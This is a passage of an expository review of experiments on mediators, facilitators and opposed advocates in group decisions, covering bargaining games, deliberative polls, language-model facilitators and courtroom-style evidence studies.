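The human mediators did significantly worse than direct talk at keeping the peace. Their job was hard because they had no training and couldn't build a reputation or announce a rule. They earned 60 points if both players accepted a recommendation, 20 if either rejected it and 40 for walking away, so they had some reason to walk away from hopeless cases. But when strong players were common, they walked away from only 36 percent of disputes in which both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50 percent under the computer's rule. They were even more lenient relative to the rule when strong players were rarer.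 This leniency may be one reason weak players were less honest with them than with the computer.

### Why a few lies undo the scheme

The blurred rule works only if a strong player accepts 0.5, and when everybody is honest, accepting and fighting are worth exactly the same to him. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the probability that an offer of 0.5 comes with a weak opponent rises from 42.9 percent to 43.7 percent. Fighting is then worth 0.503 instead of 0.5, so a strong player should reject the offer.

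He gains only 0.003 by doing so, but other strong players can make the same calculation. Once he expects them to reject even splits, his own answer matters only against a weak opponent, because a strong one will fight anyway. Against a weak opponent, who will accept, he gets 0.5 by accepting and 0.7 by fighting, so he should fight.

If a tenth of weak players lie and all strong players reject even splits, only 53 percent of disputes end peacefully. Casella and colleagues prove that any lying, by weak or strong players, leads strong players who report honestly and maximise their expected earnings to reject even splits. Even if everyone reports truthfully, strong players who expect one another to reject even splits have an interest in doing the same, and then only 56 percent of disputes end peacefully.

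The participants were more conciliatory than this. Although many weak players lied, strong players who had reported honestly still accepted almost two thirds of even splits. Their refusals were still one of the two main causes of the extra fights. The other was that weak players falsely claimed to be strong, which led the computer to walk away more often.

When strong players were rarer, the rule involved no blurring, so blurring could not have caused the fights. Many fights again happened because weak players claimed to be strong, but many also happened because strong players claimed to be weak. When the computer then recommended an even split, these strong players usually rejected it and fought. This did not reduce their earnings, because fighting a weak opponent earned them 0.7, the same amount the computer might have awarded them. Casella and colleagues suggest that some people wanted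 to decide for themselves whether to fight rather than leave it to the computer.

These results did not require the players to be confused or careless. Their choices were clearly not random, and over 90 percent of people lost less than 5 percent of their possible earnings through mistakes when they were strong, compared with 64 percent when they were weak. The mistakes reduced peace much more than they reduced earnings, because the best rule makes the parties almost indifferent between their options at the points where the mediator needs them to choose correctly.

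### Garbled messages with room for error

Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, tested a simpler kind of mediation in an experiment that they published in a journal in 2023. Only one person had a secret. A sender learned which of two equally likely states, *s* or *t*, was true, and a receiver then chose between three actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff followed by the receiver's:

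| State | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 110 / 120 | 10 / 0 | 60 / 100 |
| *t* | 80 / 0 | 10 / 120 | 130 / 90 |

If the receiver believed everything he heard, he would choose Left after hearing "*s*" and Centre after hearing "*t*". A sender in state *t* would then get 10 for telling the truth and 80 for lying. So in theory the receiver learns nothing from direct talk. He always chooses Right, and each player earns an average of 95.

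The mediator was a fixed procedure that passed on "*t*" unchanged but replaced half of all "*s*" messages with "*t*". The receiver could still trust "*s*". If he heard "*t*", there was a one-in-three chance that the state was *s*, so Right paid him more than Centre. A sender in state *t* therefore no longer had a reason to lie. She could expect 130 from an honest report and 105 from a lie, while in state *s* she could expect 85 and 60. If everyone followed these incentives, the sender's average earnings would rise to 107.5 and the receiver's to 100, even though the mediator had removed some of the information.

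Behaviour moved in the predicted direction. With direct talk, senders most commonly ended up sending the same message whatever the state, whereas with mediation they most commonly sent different messages in the two states. Mediation also raised payoffs moderately. Whether the messages described the state or recommended an action made no difference.

Mediation did not bring its full benefit. A substantial share of senders still sent the same message in both states under mediation, and receivers treated messages as more informative than they were, both with and without it. With mediation, receivers earned less than the 95 points they could have averaged by ignoring every message and choosing Right.

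The mediator raised payoffs here but did not make peace more likely in the New York game, and the incentives may partly explain the difference. A sender who lied to Blume and colleagues' mediator could expect to lose 25 points in either state. Blume and colleagues also deliberately avoided the theoretically best rule, which would have passed on 70 percent of "*s*" messages instead of 50 percent but left the receiver indifferent between Right and Centre whenever he heard "*t*". Casella and colleagues used the theoretically best rule for their game, under which a weak player had nothing to lose by lying if others were honest. The two games differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the incentives caused the different results.

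According to Blume and colleagues, a mediator has a role only if she commits to a garbling rule. A sender could garble her own messages by sometimes saying "*t*" in state *s*. But she earns 110 if the receiver believes "*s*" and only 60 if he hears "*t*", so she would always say "*s*" when it was true. The receiver would then know that "*t*" was also true whenever he heard it, and would choose Centre. A mediator can garble the messages because she has no stake in the receiver's choice and follows a rule set in advance. Blume and colleagues assumed this commitment rather than testing it, because a program applied the rule in their experiment.

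The same idea can protect people who report misconduct. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024), an overview with the same title as their experiment, describes a 2019 experiment by Chassang and Zehnder on whistleblowing in organisations. It compared direct questions with two forms of garbling. In one, a mediator blurred the reports. In the other, called randomised response, a private random event, such as a die roll, determined which question each respondent answered, so nobody else could be sure what a "yes" meant. Mediation brought out more information, as predicted. Randomised response should have been useless in that setting but did better than expected. It might suit a group that can't find a mediator everyone trusts.

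However, randomised response does not guarantee honesty. In another experiment, Blume and colleagues paid people a bonus for truthful answers. The bonus was too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning, but large enough with the garbling. People became more willing to tell the truth, but many still lied. Anyone who assumed that all answers were truthful would therefore have misestimated the extent of misconduct.

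### Accepting less peace for sturdier rules

Casella and colleagues suggest changing the mediator's rule so that honesty and acceptance earn strictly more than the alternatives. This lowers the amount of peace that the rule could achieve among perfectly honest players. The table compares three possible rules for their game when strong and weak players are equally common:

| Mediator's rule | Peace if all are honest and accept | Weak player who is honest earns | Weak player who lies earns |
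|---|---|---|---|
| Blurs; walks away from half of the disputes in which both claim strength | 87.5% | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Never blurs; walks away from four fifths of them | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Never blurs; walks away from all of them | 75% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Under the second rule, a strong player receives an offer of 0.5 only when his opponent has also claimed to be strong. If he expects other strong players to accept, he should accept too unless more than three quarters of weak players lie. With the computer mediator in New York, about 38 percent of weak players lied, so this much lying need not make strong players reject even splits. But the rule still gives weak players no reason to prefer telling the truth.

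Under the third rule, a weak player who lies loses an eighth of his expected earnings. An honest strong player never has to decide whether to accept an even split, because he gets either an offer of 0.7 or no offer. A designer who expects some dishonesty would probably do better with this rule than with the first, although its best possible result is 12.5 percentage points lower.

Casella and colleagues did not test either of these alternatives with people. The rule they used when strong players were rarer also had no blurring, and it did not bring more peace than direct talk. That rule left weak players indifferent between honesty and lying, so removing the blurring is probably not enough unless lying also leaves them worse off than honesty.

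Designers should also measure the outcome they care about rather than use honesty as a substitute. An organisation that surveyed weak parties in the New York game would have judged mediation a great success, because honest reports roughly doubled. As with the one-way chat in the Hamburg committees, the extra honesty could help only if others responded to it in the right way.

It therefore helps to record why disputes fail, and not only how many do, because different failures call for different changes. If the mediator often walks away because both parties have claimed to be strong, the rule needs to do more to deter false claims. If the parties often reject her recommendations, she should recommend divisions they would accept even if they suspected some lying.

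### Third parties in disputes without secrets

A third party may also try to make peace by persuading or threatening people. Gerald Eisenkopf ran two experiments on this in Konstanz. The parties had no private information about their strength in either experiment, so the third party could help only by changing what they were willing to do.

*Mediation and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf, 2009) reports the first experiment, which had 323 participants. Two players could take balls from a shared pool of 20. A ball was worth 1 point to a player who took it in the first round, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Any balls left at the end were worth 4 points each, and the players split those points equally. If both players left the pool alone, each earned 40 points, but selfish players would empty it in the first round and earn 10 each.

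Some pairs had a mediator, who sent both players the same opening message and later chatted with each of them separately. The players could not write to each other. After each round, everyone saw how many balls each player had taken, and some mediators could then pay to deduct points from a player.

Communication reduced the number of balls people took. When the mediator could also punish, and threatened at the outset to do so, the pairs usually achieved the best outcome. Punishment without communication also reduced taking, but its cost used up most of the gain. A mediator who earned twice as much from one player's success as from the other's did as well as an impartial one, and one with a fixed salary did almost as well.

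If cooperation failed when players could communicate but faced no threat of punishment, the loser ended up with less than losers who had not communicated at all. Eisenkopf had predicted that some players would use talk to reassure the other side and then take the balls the other had left. *Mediation and Conflict Prevention* (Eisenkopf and Bächtiger, 2013), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern. A mediator who persuades one party to be generous but cannot restrain the other can therefore do harm.

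In *Communication and Conflict Management*, Eisenkopf (2015) then tested whether a third party adds anything when the opponents can talk to each other. He used a contest in which two players each received 1,000 points per round and could spend them to improve their chances of winning a prize. A player who spent three times as much as his opponent was three times as likely to win. Spending only shifted the chances, so it was wasted for the pair as a whole. Selfish players would spend 250 points each.

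The 273 participants played 50 rounds, with the same opponent throughout. They could not communicate in the first 10 rounds. In the next 15, some pairs could chat, some chatted with a third party present, and some had a third party who could also deduct points. The third party earned the average of what the contestants around her earned, so she had a stake in peace. In the last 25 rounds, nobody could chat or punish. In one version of the contest, players could win a prize of 1,000 points every round. In the other, the winner of one randomly chosen round took a single prize of 50,000. The table shows the average number of points that each contestant spent per round:

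| | Many prizes, during the chat rounds | Many prizes, afterwards | Single prize, during the chat rounds | Single prize, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 226.5 | 197.8 | 222.5 | 238.7 |
| Contestants chat | 31.8 | 29.0 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| Third party joins the chat | 16.2 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 19.4 |
| Third party joins and can punish | 2.2 | 29.3 | 95.9 | 134.8 |

Chatting cut spending sharply, and most of the reduction lasted after the chat had ended. Adding a third party, with or without the power to punish, made no significant difference. Each figure comes from only 13 or 14 pairs, and a few pairs that kept fighting had a large effect on the averages, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. But a third party had little room to improve the results, because median spending during the chat rounds was 1 point in every version with chat.

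Agreements lasted less often with only one prize. By the end, 42 percent of pairs who had been able to chat were at peace, compared with 70 percent with many prizes, where players could take turns winning and end up with equal earnings. Pairs that had spent more before they could talk also found peace slightly harder to reach. The published version of the study, *The long-run effects of communication as a conflict resolution mechanism* (Eisenkopf, 2018), also concludes that third parties added nothing.

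The two experiments seem to disagree about punishment, but players in the pool game could not talk to each other when a mediator was present. They had to rely on her, and her threats gave each player a reason to expect restraint from the other. In the contest, players could make an agreement themselves.

Opponents who already know the relevant facts should therefore try talking directly first, which costs less than hiring a mediator. A confidential mediator is more promising when honesty would expose a weakness that the other side could exploit. Even then, a group should compare the mediator's results with those of direct talk.

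## Adding a facilitator and rules of discussion

Unlike a confidential mediator, a facilitator works in the open and can change only how members talk to each other. She may divide speaking time, ask members to give reasons for their proposals, raise the interests of people who are absent, and summarise the discussion. Organisers often also give her rules to enforce, such as requiring members to justify their opinions and respect those of others.

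A facilitator or rules of discussion might restrain a selfish member by making it harder to dominate the meeting or claim money without explaining why. But few experimenters have measured what a facilitator adds to ordinary discussion, and hardly any have done so where members could gain at one another's expense. More often, they test a facilitator together with other changes, so the facilitator's own effect is unclear. In Nairobi, for example, the consensus teams had to reach agreement as well as give reasons.

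### Ground rules in like-minded groups

People who already agree often end up with more extreme views after discussing a subject, which psychologists call group polarisation. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) tested whether norms of deliberation could prevent this. All three also worked on *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018), a Finnish study of conversations about the Swedish language. According to its subtitle, discussion rules with moderation counteract polarisation in like-minded groups.

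This is the most direct evidence that structure adds something to plain talk. But it concerns rules and moderation together, so it doesn't show whether rules would be enough without someone to enforce them. Lindell and colleagues note that few studies can analyse these factors systematically. The outcome measured was also people's opinions on an issue, not what they did with money.

A 2015 experiment by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä shows how like-minded groups behave when every group has a moderator. The researchers surveyed people around Turku in Finland and scored their attitudes to immigration from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most favourable). They left out people with middling views and randomly assigned others to like-minded or mixed groups of about eight. In all, 207 people took part in a day of discussion. Trained moderators read out rules about respect, openness and giving reasons, and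 stepped in only if somebody dominated or withdrew completely.

Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it by 1.8 points in mixed groups and by 0.67 points in groups of opponents only, where theories of polarisation predict a shift the other way. Most of the 0.67 may have nothing to do with the discussion, because opponents who stayed at home and only filled in the questionnaires also became more favourable, by 0.49 points. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more extreme, despite having the same moderators and rules.

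Organisers can also prepare members beforehand without intervening in the discussion itself. In *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups* (2025), Jachimowicz had some participants do a short exercise before a group decision about a politically charged donation. They pictured what they wanted, identified what stood in the way, and made an if-then plan for dealing with it. She concludes that such preparation can modestly increase engagement without necessarily changing the outcome.

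### Whether the advantaged get their way

Facilitated discussion might still favour members who are used to being listened to. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for this in 21 deliberative polls, in which randomly sampled citizens discuss policy in small, lightly moderated groups. The data cover 5,736 people in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 combinations of group and issue.

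They put every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1. For a group whose average attitude moves from *m*₁ to *m*₂, and whose standard deviation moves from *s*₁ to *s*₂, they defined three possible distortions:

- *Homogenisation* is *s*₁ − *s*₂, which is positive if members' views become more alike.
- *Polarisation* is the size of the move from *m*₁ to *m*₂, counted as positive if it goes towards the nearer end of the scale and negative if it goes the other way.
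- *Domination* is the size of the same move, counted as positive if it goes towards the initial average of the group's advantaged members.

They defined advantage in four ways: being male, having more education, having a higher income, and all three together.

| | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
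| Domination, across the four definitions | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

All of these averages are tiny. If just five members of a group of twenty each lowered their score by 0.1, the group's average would move by 0.025. Individuals changed their scores by 0.2 on average, but the group averages stayed near zero because these changes largely offset each other. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

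Domination is the measure closest to self-serving advocacy. It should be positive if well-off members regularly talked their groups into policies that suited the well-off. The averages test this only roughly, because they include issues on which the well-off had nothing at stake.

Luskin and colleagues had no unmoderated groups to compare, so their results can't be credited to the moderators. They point to other features of the polls as likely explanations: participants receive balanced briefing material, organisers assign them to groups at random, nobody asks them to reach a decision, and shows of hands are discouraged. A committee dividing a budget can't copy the last two because it has to decide.

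A group can choose its decision rule. Luskin and colleagues find little systematic evidence on particular design features, but they cite Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) as an exception. Karpowitz and his co-authors varied the number of women in a group and the rule for reaching a decision. Women generally had less voice and authority than men, but the gap disappeared when groups with few women had to agree unanimously and when groups with many women decided by majority. One plausible reason is that people listen to a member whose consent they need. If so, a veto can help an outnumbered member be heard without a facilitator, though it gives a selfish member the same advantage.

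### Drawing out quiet members

Experimenters have struggled to isolate the effect of facilitators, partly because no two people facilitate alike. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this easier because a researcher can give hundreds of groups the same facilitator with the same instructions.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups. Each group had five members and ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The full set of 30 facts about the cities favoured one city, but the facts each member received favoured another, so a group could find the best city only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task.

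Some groups had no help. Others saw one message at the start, which said that people might have different information and should encourage everyone to share it. A third set had an untrained participant as facilitator, and a fourth had a language model that wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to hear from everybody and keep track of pros and cons, and neither knew any of the facts.

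| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose stated facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The language model brought out significantly more facts than any of the alternatives. A single sentence of guidance had almost half the effect, though this was not quite significant. The model probably succeeded by calling on people. It addressed a member directly in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. The human facilitators did poorly, but this is weak evidence of how trained ones would do.

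None of this improved decisions by a statistically significant amount (last row). In at least 40 percent of the groups with a language model, the facts shared in the discussion favored the best city, but the group chose another. These groups evidently gave too much weight to what they already believed.

In a similar experiment, facilitation did improve the choice. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, two of which nobody else saw. After every message, one language model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for a neglected candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, a second model wrote the facilitator's message. In some groups everyone saw this message, while in others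 each member had a private facilitator.

With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without help. The shared facilitator also led members to reveal more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without help). The private facilitators had no significant effect on how many of these facts members revealed, but their groups spent less time repeating what everybody already knew.

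Several differences could explain why this facilitator helped and the earlier one did not. The groups were smaller, members could find the right answer by counting top ratings, and they earned a bonus for finding it, whereas Alsobay and colleagues paid a flat fee. The facilitator also argued against early favourites. But part of the gain may have come from members agreeing more, not from judging the candidates better. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Persuading one dissenter to join two members who already favoured the best candidate would therefore have raised the score.

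Nobody in either experiment had a reason to hide anything. A shy member will probably say what he knows when called on, but a member who has kept quiet because a fact hurts his case can offer a different fact instead.

### Summaries, reasons and absent interests

Facilitators also sum up, and a good summary might help a divided group see what it can accept. Tessler and colleagues built the best-known program for this in 2024 and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one language model drafts statements on behalf of the group and another predicts how far each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticise the draft, and the program revises it. More than 56 percent of participants preferred the program's statements. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that in a large British study the program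 got better ratings than human mediators. ("Mediator" has its everyday meaning here.)

High endorsement of a statement is weak evidence that members will restrain their self-interest. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the program looks for common ground, which consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. A member can accept such a statement and still take as much as he had intended. Critics also object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think that discussion should aim at consensus.

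Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested summaries and requests for reasons in live discussions with real money at stake. In their main study, 675 people in groups of three divided a donation budget among charities. Each group did this three times, with five minutes of typed chat each time. One round had no facilitator, one had a language model that mainly summarised, and one had a model that looked for specific failings, such as agreeing too early, and responded to them. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

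Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but groups already agreed closely without help, so there was little room for improvement. The second facilitator stepped in 636 times because members had given no justification or were settling too soon. Yet members used words such as "because" and "therefore" about equally often with either facilitator. This is a crude measure of reasoning, but it provides no evidence that asking for reasons produced more of them.

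Members preferred having a facilitator, and in almost 200 comments they said that it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the transcripts, turns were about as unevenly spread among the three members with a facilitator as without one, and members spoke slightly less. In a smaller study that used three models as facilitators with simpler instructions, the facilitators wrote far more than the people did. One wrote 579 words per discussion, while the three members together wrote about 100. Participants liked the two wordiest models better than the briefest.

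No trial has tested a facilitator who speaks for people outside the group. The closest example is the contrarian message in the hiring experiment, which argued for a neglected candidate rather than for someone outside the group. Groups that received this message usually also received a summary, so the message's separate effect is unknown.

The trials with language models also do not show whether facilitation restrains selfishness. In the tasks with cities and candidates, all members had the same interest, and in the charity task, no member could keep any of the money. An experimenter could test this by taking a game in which members can enrich themselves, such as the Karlsruhe division between a group and a refugee organisation, and adding a facilitator to a random half of the chats.

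### When the facilitator steers the group

A facilitator may use her influence to benefit herself or whoever hired her. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested the effect of biased moderators on a class of 107 students who had to vote on their own writing and exam requirements. The students first discussed the options in groups of about five. Some moderators, chosen at random, stayed neutral, while the others made limited interventions in favour of one option. These interventions substantially affected the students' attitudes and votes. Spada and Vreeland warn that interest groups could use the same method to hijack the meetings at which villages around the world choose development projects.

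Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu found in 2006 that the danger of leaders swaying a group's conclusions is real outside the classroom. They studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to meetings. This prevented communities from picking leaders who already shared their views, so any systematic match between leaders and their meetings' conclusions had to come from the leaders. The study found that leaders had a large influence on those conclusions.

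A facilitator can steer a group even when nobody has bad intentions. In the charity experiment, the Global Fund for Women received an average share 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points lower with the one that looked for failings. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory. A few differences should appear by chance across nine charities and two facilitators, but both of these were significant at the 0.1 percent level, which would be rare by chance alone. In the transcripts, the facilitators kept restating splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made a number that one person mentioned in passing look like a serious option.

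If a facilitator restates earlier proposals in every summary, a self-serving member could propose an extreme division early and have the facilitator keep repeating it.

The shift produced none of the usual warning signs. Agreement was no lower than in unfacilitated groups, and members reported more trust in the process under the facilitators that shifted the money. Comparing final allocations with and without a facilitator revealed the problem.

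Researchers have tried few safeguards and properly tested even fewer. Both hidden-profile experiments withheld the facts from the facilitator so that it could not push the group toward a right or wrong answer. Neither compared it with an informed facilitator, so how much this helped is unknown. Withholding facts would not have prevented the shift in donations, because that facilitator had nothing to gain and needed no secret knowledge to cause it. Parisi and colleagues wrote their second set of instructions partly to guard against overconfidence and false neutrality, but it produced a larger shift than the first.

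An organiser who runs many meetings can at least assign facilitators at random and check whether decisions differ between facilitators, to detect steering. A single committee can't do that, but it can have members write down their preferred division before anyone speaks, then compare the final decision with what they wrote. A large gap may only mean that members persuaded each other, but if the decision moved towards a proposal that one member made and the facilitator kept repeating, the group should reopen the question without that facilitator.

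## Having opposed advocates argue before a judge

Structured debate makes use of self-interest, whereas a facilitator asks members to be fair to one another. Each advocate gains by exposing what the other leaves out, so a judge can learn more from two selfish advocates than from either one alone.

### When silence gives the answer away

The theory starts with a single advocate. Suppose a department head asks a board to fund a project worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 million, each equally likely. He has an audit that proves the value, which he can show or withhold but can't forge. He wants the board's estimate of the value to be as high as possible.

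If the board takes silence to mean an average project, worth 3, he shows the audit when the value is 4 or 5. Silence then means that the value is 1, 2 or 3, so a board that thinks this through lowers its estimate to 2. He then gains by showing the audit at 3 as well. That lowers the estimate after silence to 1.5, so he also gains by showing it at 2. In the end he stays silent only when the project is worth 1, and the board knows it. Economists call this process unravelling.

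Unravelling happens only if the board is sceptical. A trusting board that assumes a value of 3 whenever it is shown no audit overestimates the two worst projects. Suppose a rival also has a copy of the audit and wants the lowest possible estimate. The rival shows it when the value is 1 or 2, and the department head shows it when the value is 4 or 5. Neither has a reason to show it when the value is 3, but the board already assumes 3, so even a trusting board gets every value right.

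Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competing advocates help a judge find the truth, assuming the advocates can prove what they know. If the judge reasons strategically, and knows which facts matter and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary. Otherwise, adding a competitor is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the central condition is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

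That condition fails when both sides want to hide the same fact. Suppose two department heads compete for one grant, and the board can fund either project or return the money. Each head earns 10 if he wins. Both have a report showing that demand for either project has collapsed. If both withhold it, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5. If either reveals it, the board returns the money and both get nothing. Both therefore want the grant awarded, at the funder's expense, so they will attack each other's budgets and staffing but never mention demand. A sceptical board could refuse to pay without proof of demand, but only if it thinks to ask for it.

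*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding advocates can also leave the judge worse off when proving something takes money or effort, because each advocate has less reason to do it if he expects another to reveal more. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who weighs the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. The parties know more than the investigator, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither method is always better.

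### Partisan and neutral attorneys

Lawyers call a procedure adversarial if partisan advocates find and present the evidence, and inquisitorial if the judge or other neutral officials do most of this work. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether partisans give the judge more or better evidence. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in the case of a man who stabbed a friend after the friend knocked him down in a tavern. The students bought facts about the case, each at a higher price than the last, and then chose which to pass on to the judge.

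Half of the students represented one of the men and believed their pay depended partly on winning. The others were told to help the judge decide fairly and accurately, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student found would favour his side.

Partisan attorneys gave the judge almost no evidence that hurt their own side, while neutral attorneys presented roughly the mix they had found. The table shows the approximate share of the evidence reaching the judge that favoured a given party.

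| Facts found that favoured the party | Both attorneys neutral | Only this party's attorney partisan | Both attorneys partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

A partisan facing a neutral attorney skewed the evidence toward his own side in every case. When two partisans faced each other, their biases cancelled out if the facts were balanced, but if the facts favored one side, they made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

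This happened because the weaker side searched harder. Partisans who faced another partisan and found that only 25 percent of the facts helped them bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of which helped them. Partisans on the stronger side bought 17, about 13 of which helped them. If each side shows only the facts that help it, the weaker side supplies 7 out of 20, or 35 percent, which is close to the observed share.

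Opposition did not bring out more evidence in total. Pairs of partisans gave the judge 18 or 19 different facts, and pairs of neutral attorneys gave about 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the tilt towards the weaker side helps depends on why that side looked weak. Searching for more facts corrects the judge's view if the first ones found were unrepresentative, but it hides how strong the case against the party is if he was in the wrong. Lind and colleagues measured the evidence and not the verdicts, so their experiment can't show which happens more often.

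Thibaut and Walker collected this and related experiments in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, which Diamond and Zeisel reviewed two years later. One experiment studied bias in the judge. Half of the participants first read about similar cases, most of which involved unlawful acts, and this biased them towards a guilty verdict. Everyone then received the same 50 facts, 25 for each side. Some heard all 50 from one presenter, and others heard 25 from a prosecutor and 25 from a defender. The biased participants gave more guilty verdicts, but the bias had less effect when there were two presenters. Since the facts were identical, the second presenter must have changed how people listened. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them but listen less critically to someone they think is balanced.

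The side that spoke last also had more influence. A committee that hears two advocates in turn should therefore vary the order between cases, or have both submit their arguments before either sees the other's.

Thibaut and Walker thought their results favoured Anglo-American courts over continental European ones. Diamond and Zeisel disagreed because the experiments had compared extremes, whereas real continental trials also have lawyers for both sides. They also doubted that a busy lawyer who found unfavourable evidence early on would search harder, since he could turn to a case he was more likely to win. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred the adversarial procedure, but people can like a procedure that gets the facts wrong.

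The opponent's knowledge also matters. In 2000 Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared the two procedures by whether a hidden fact came to light. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the fact, and the adversarial one did better when the other party had some hint of it. The theory predicts this, because a rival cannot expose an omission he knows nothing about. A follow-up, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), examined cases in which the decisive facts never came out and the judge still had to decide.

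### Paid advisers who can lie

Members of real committees often make claims that nobody can prove. If two opposed advisers are free to lie and the judge doesn't know which one is on his side, theory predicts that he will learn nothing from them.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, tested this prediction with 324 students. The students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a mathematics problem from a college entrance test, winning 50 cents if they were right and losing 50 cents if they were wrong. Before each problem, two of them, acting as advisers, saw the correct answer and told the others "a" or "b". One adviser gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who didn't. The other adviser's payoffs were reversed. With 11 listeners, each adviser could win or lose up to $5.50. The listeners knew that the advisers had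 opposite incentives, but not which adviser had which. The advisers were anonymous and changed with each problem.

In other versions, advisers paid a fine for lying, or the experimenter checked their statements and silently replaced false ones with the correct answer. In two further versions, each adviser had three turns to argue and reply to the other, and the listeners then read the transcript. The table shows changes in percentage points, relative to opposed advisers alone in the middle column and to students who received no advice in the last column.

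| Version | True statements by advisers | Correct answers by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed advisers alone | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Advisers exchange reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |
| Advisers exchange reasons, at $1 per turn | −5 (not significant) | +43 |

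Boudreau and McCubbins conclude in their abstract that competition alone improves decisions, but their evidence is mixed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 14-point gain runs from just below zero to 28 points. The rise in correct answers was significant in one of their statistical models but not in another, and the rise in earnings was not significant in either. Any gain came mainly from problems on which both advisers gave the same answer. Listeners seem to have assumed that advisers who agreed were telling the truth. That assumption was nearly always right, because both advisers lied on the same problem only twice.

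The checks made advisers more truthful only when those caught lying were fined. A $1 fine made advisers about as truthful as a $15 fine, even though an adviser could have earned $5.50 by misleading all 11 listeners. Apparently a small fine was enough to discourage most lies, perhaps because advisers couldn't be sure that a lie would work.

The exchange of reasons comes closest to a structured debate. The adviser on the listeners' side always told the truth and the other always lied, so the listeners always heard contradictory answers. Exchanging reasons did not make either adviser more honest, but the listeners still did far better than students without advice. A reason can show a listener how to solve a problem he could not have solved alone, and he can then check the solution himself.

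Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to ask which listeners benefit. With opposed advisers alone, students with low mathematics scores still did worse than students with high scores. Fines, checks and reasons each closed this gap. But even after reading the reasons, students did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones, which suggests that an argument helps only a judge who can follow it.

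### When the judge cannot check

Listeners do badly when they can check neither the claims nor the reasons given for them. Suppose the true cost of a project is 10, and one adviser wants the board to overestimate it while the other wants the board to underestimate it. If the board knows that each adviser distorts the cost by 5, it can take the midpoint of their claims, 15 and 5, and get the right answer. But if one distorts it by 8 and the other by 2, the board hears 18 and 8, and the midpoint of 13 is wrong. The board can't correct for this if it doesn't know how biased each adviser is. Political scientists say an adviser who leaves the listener unsure whom to believe has jammed the opponent's message.

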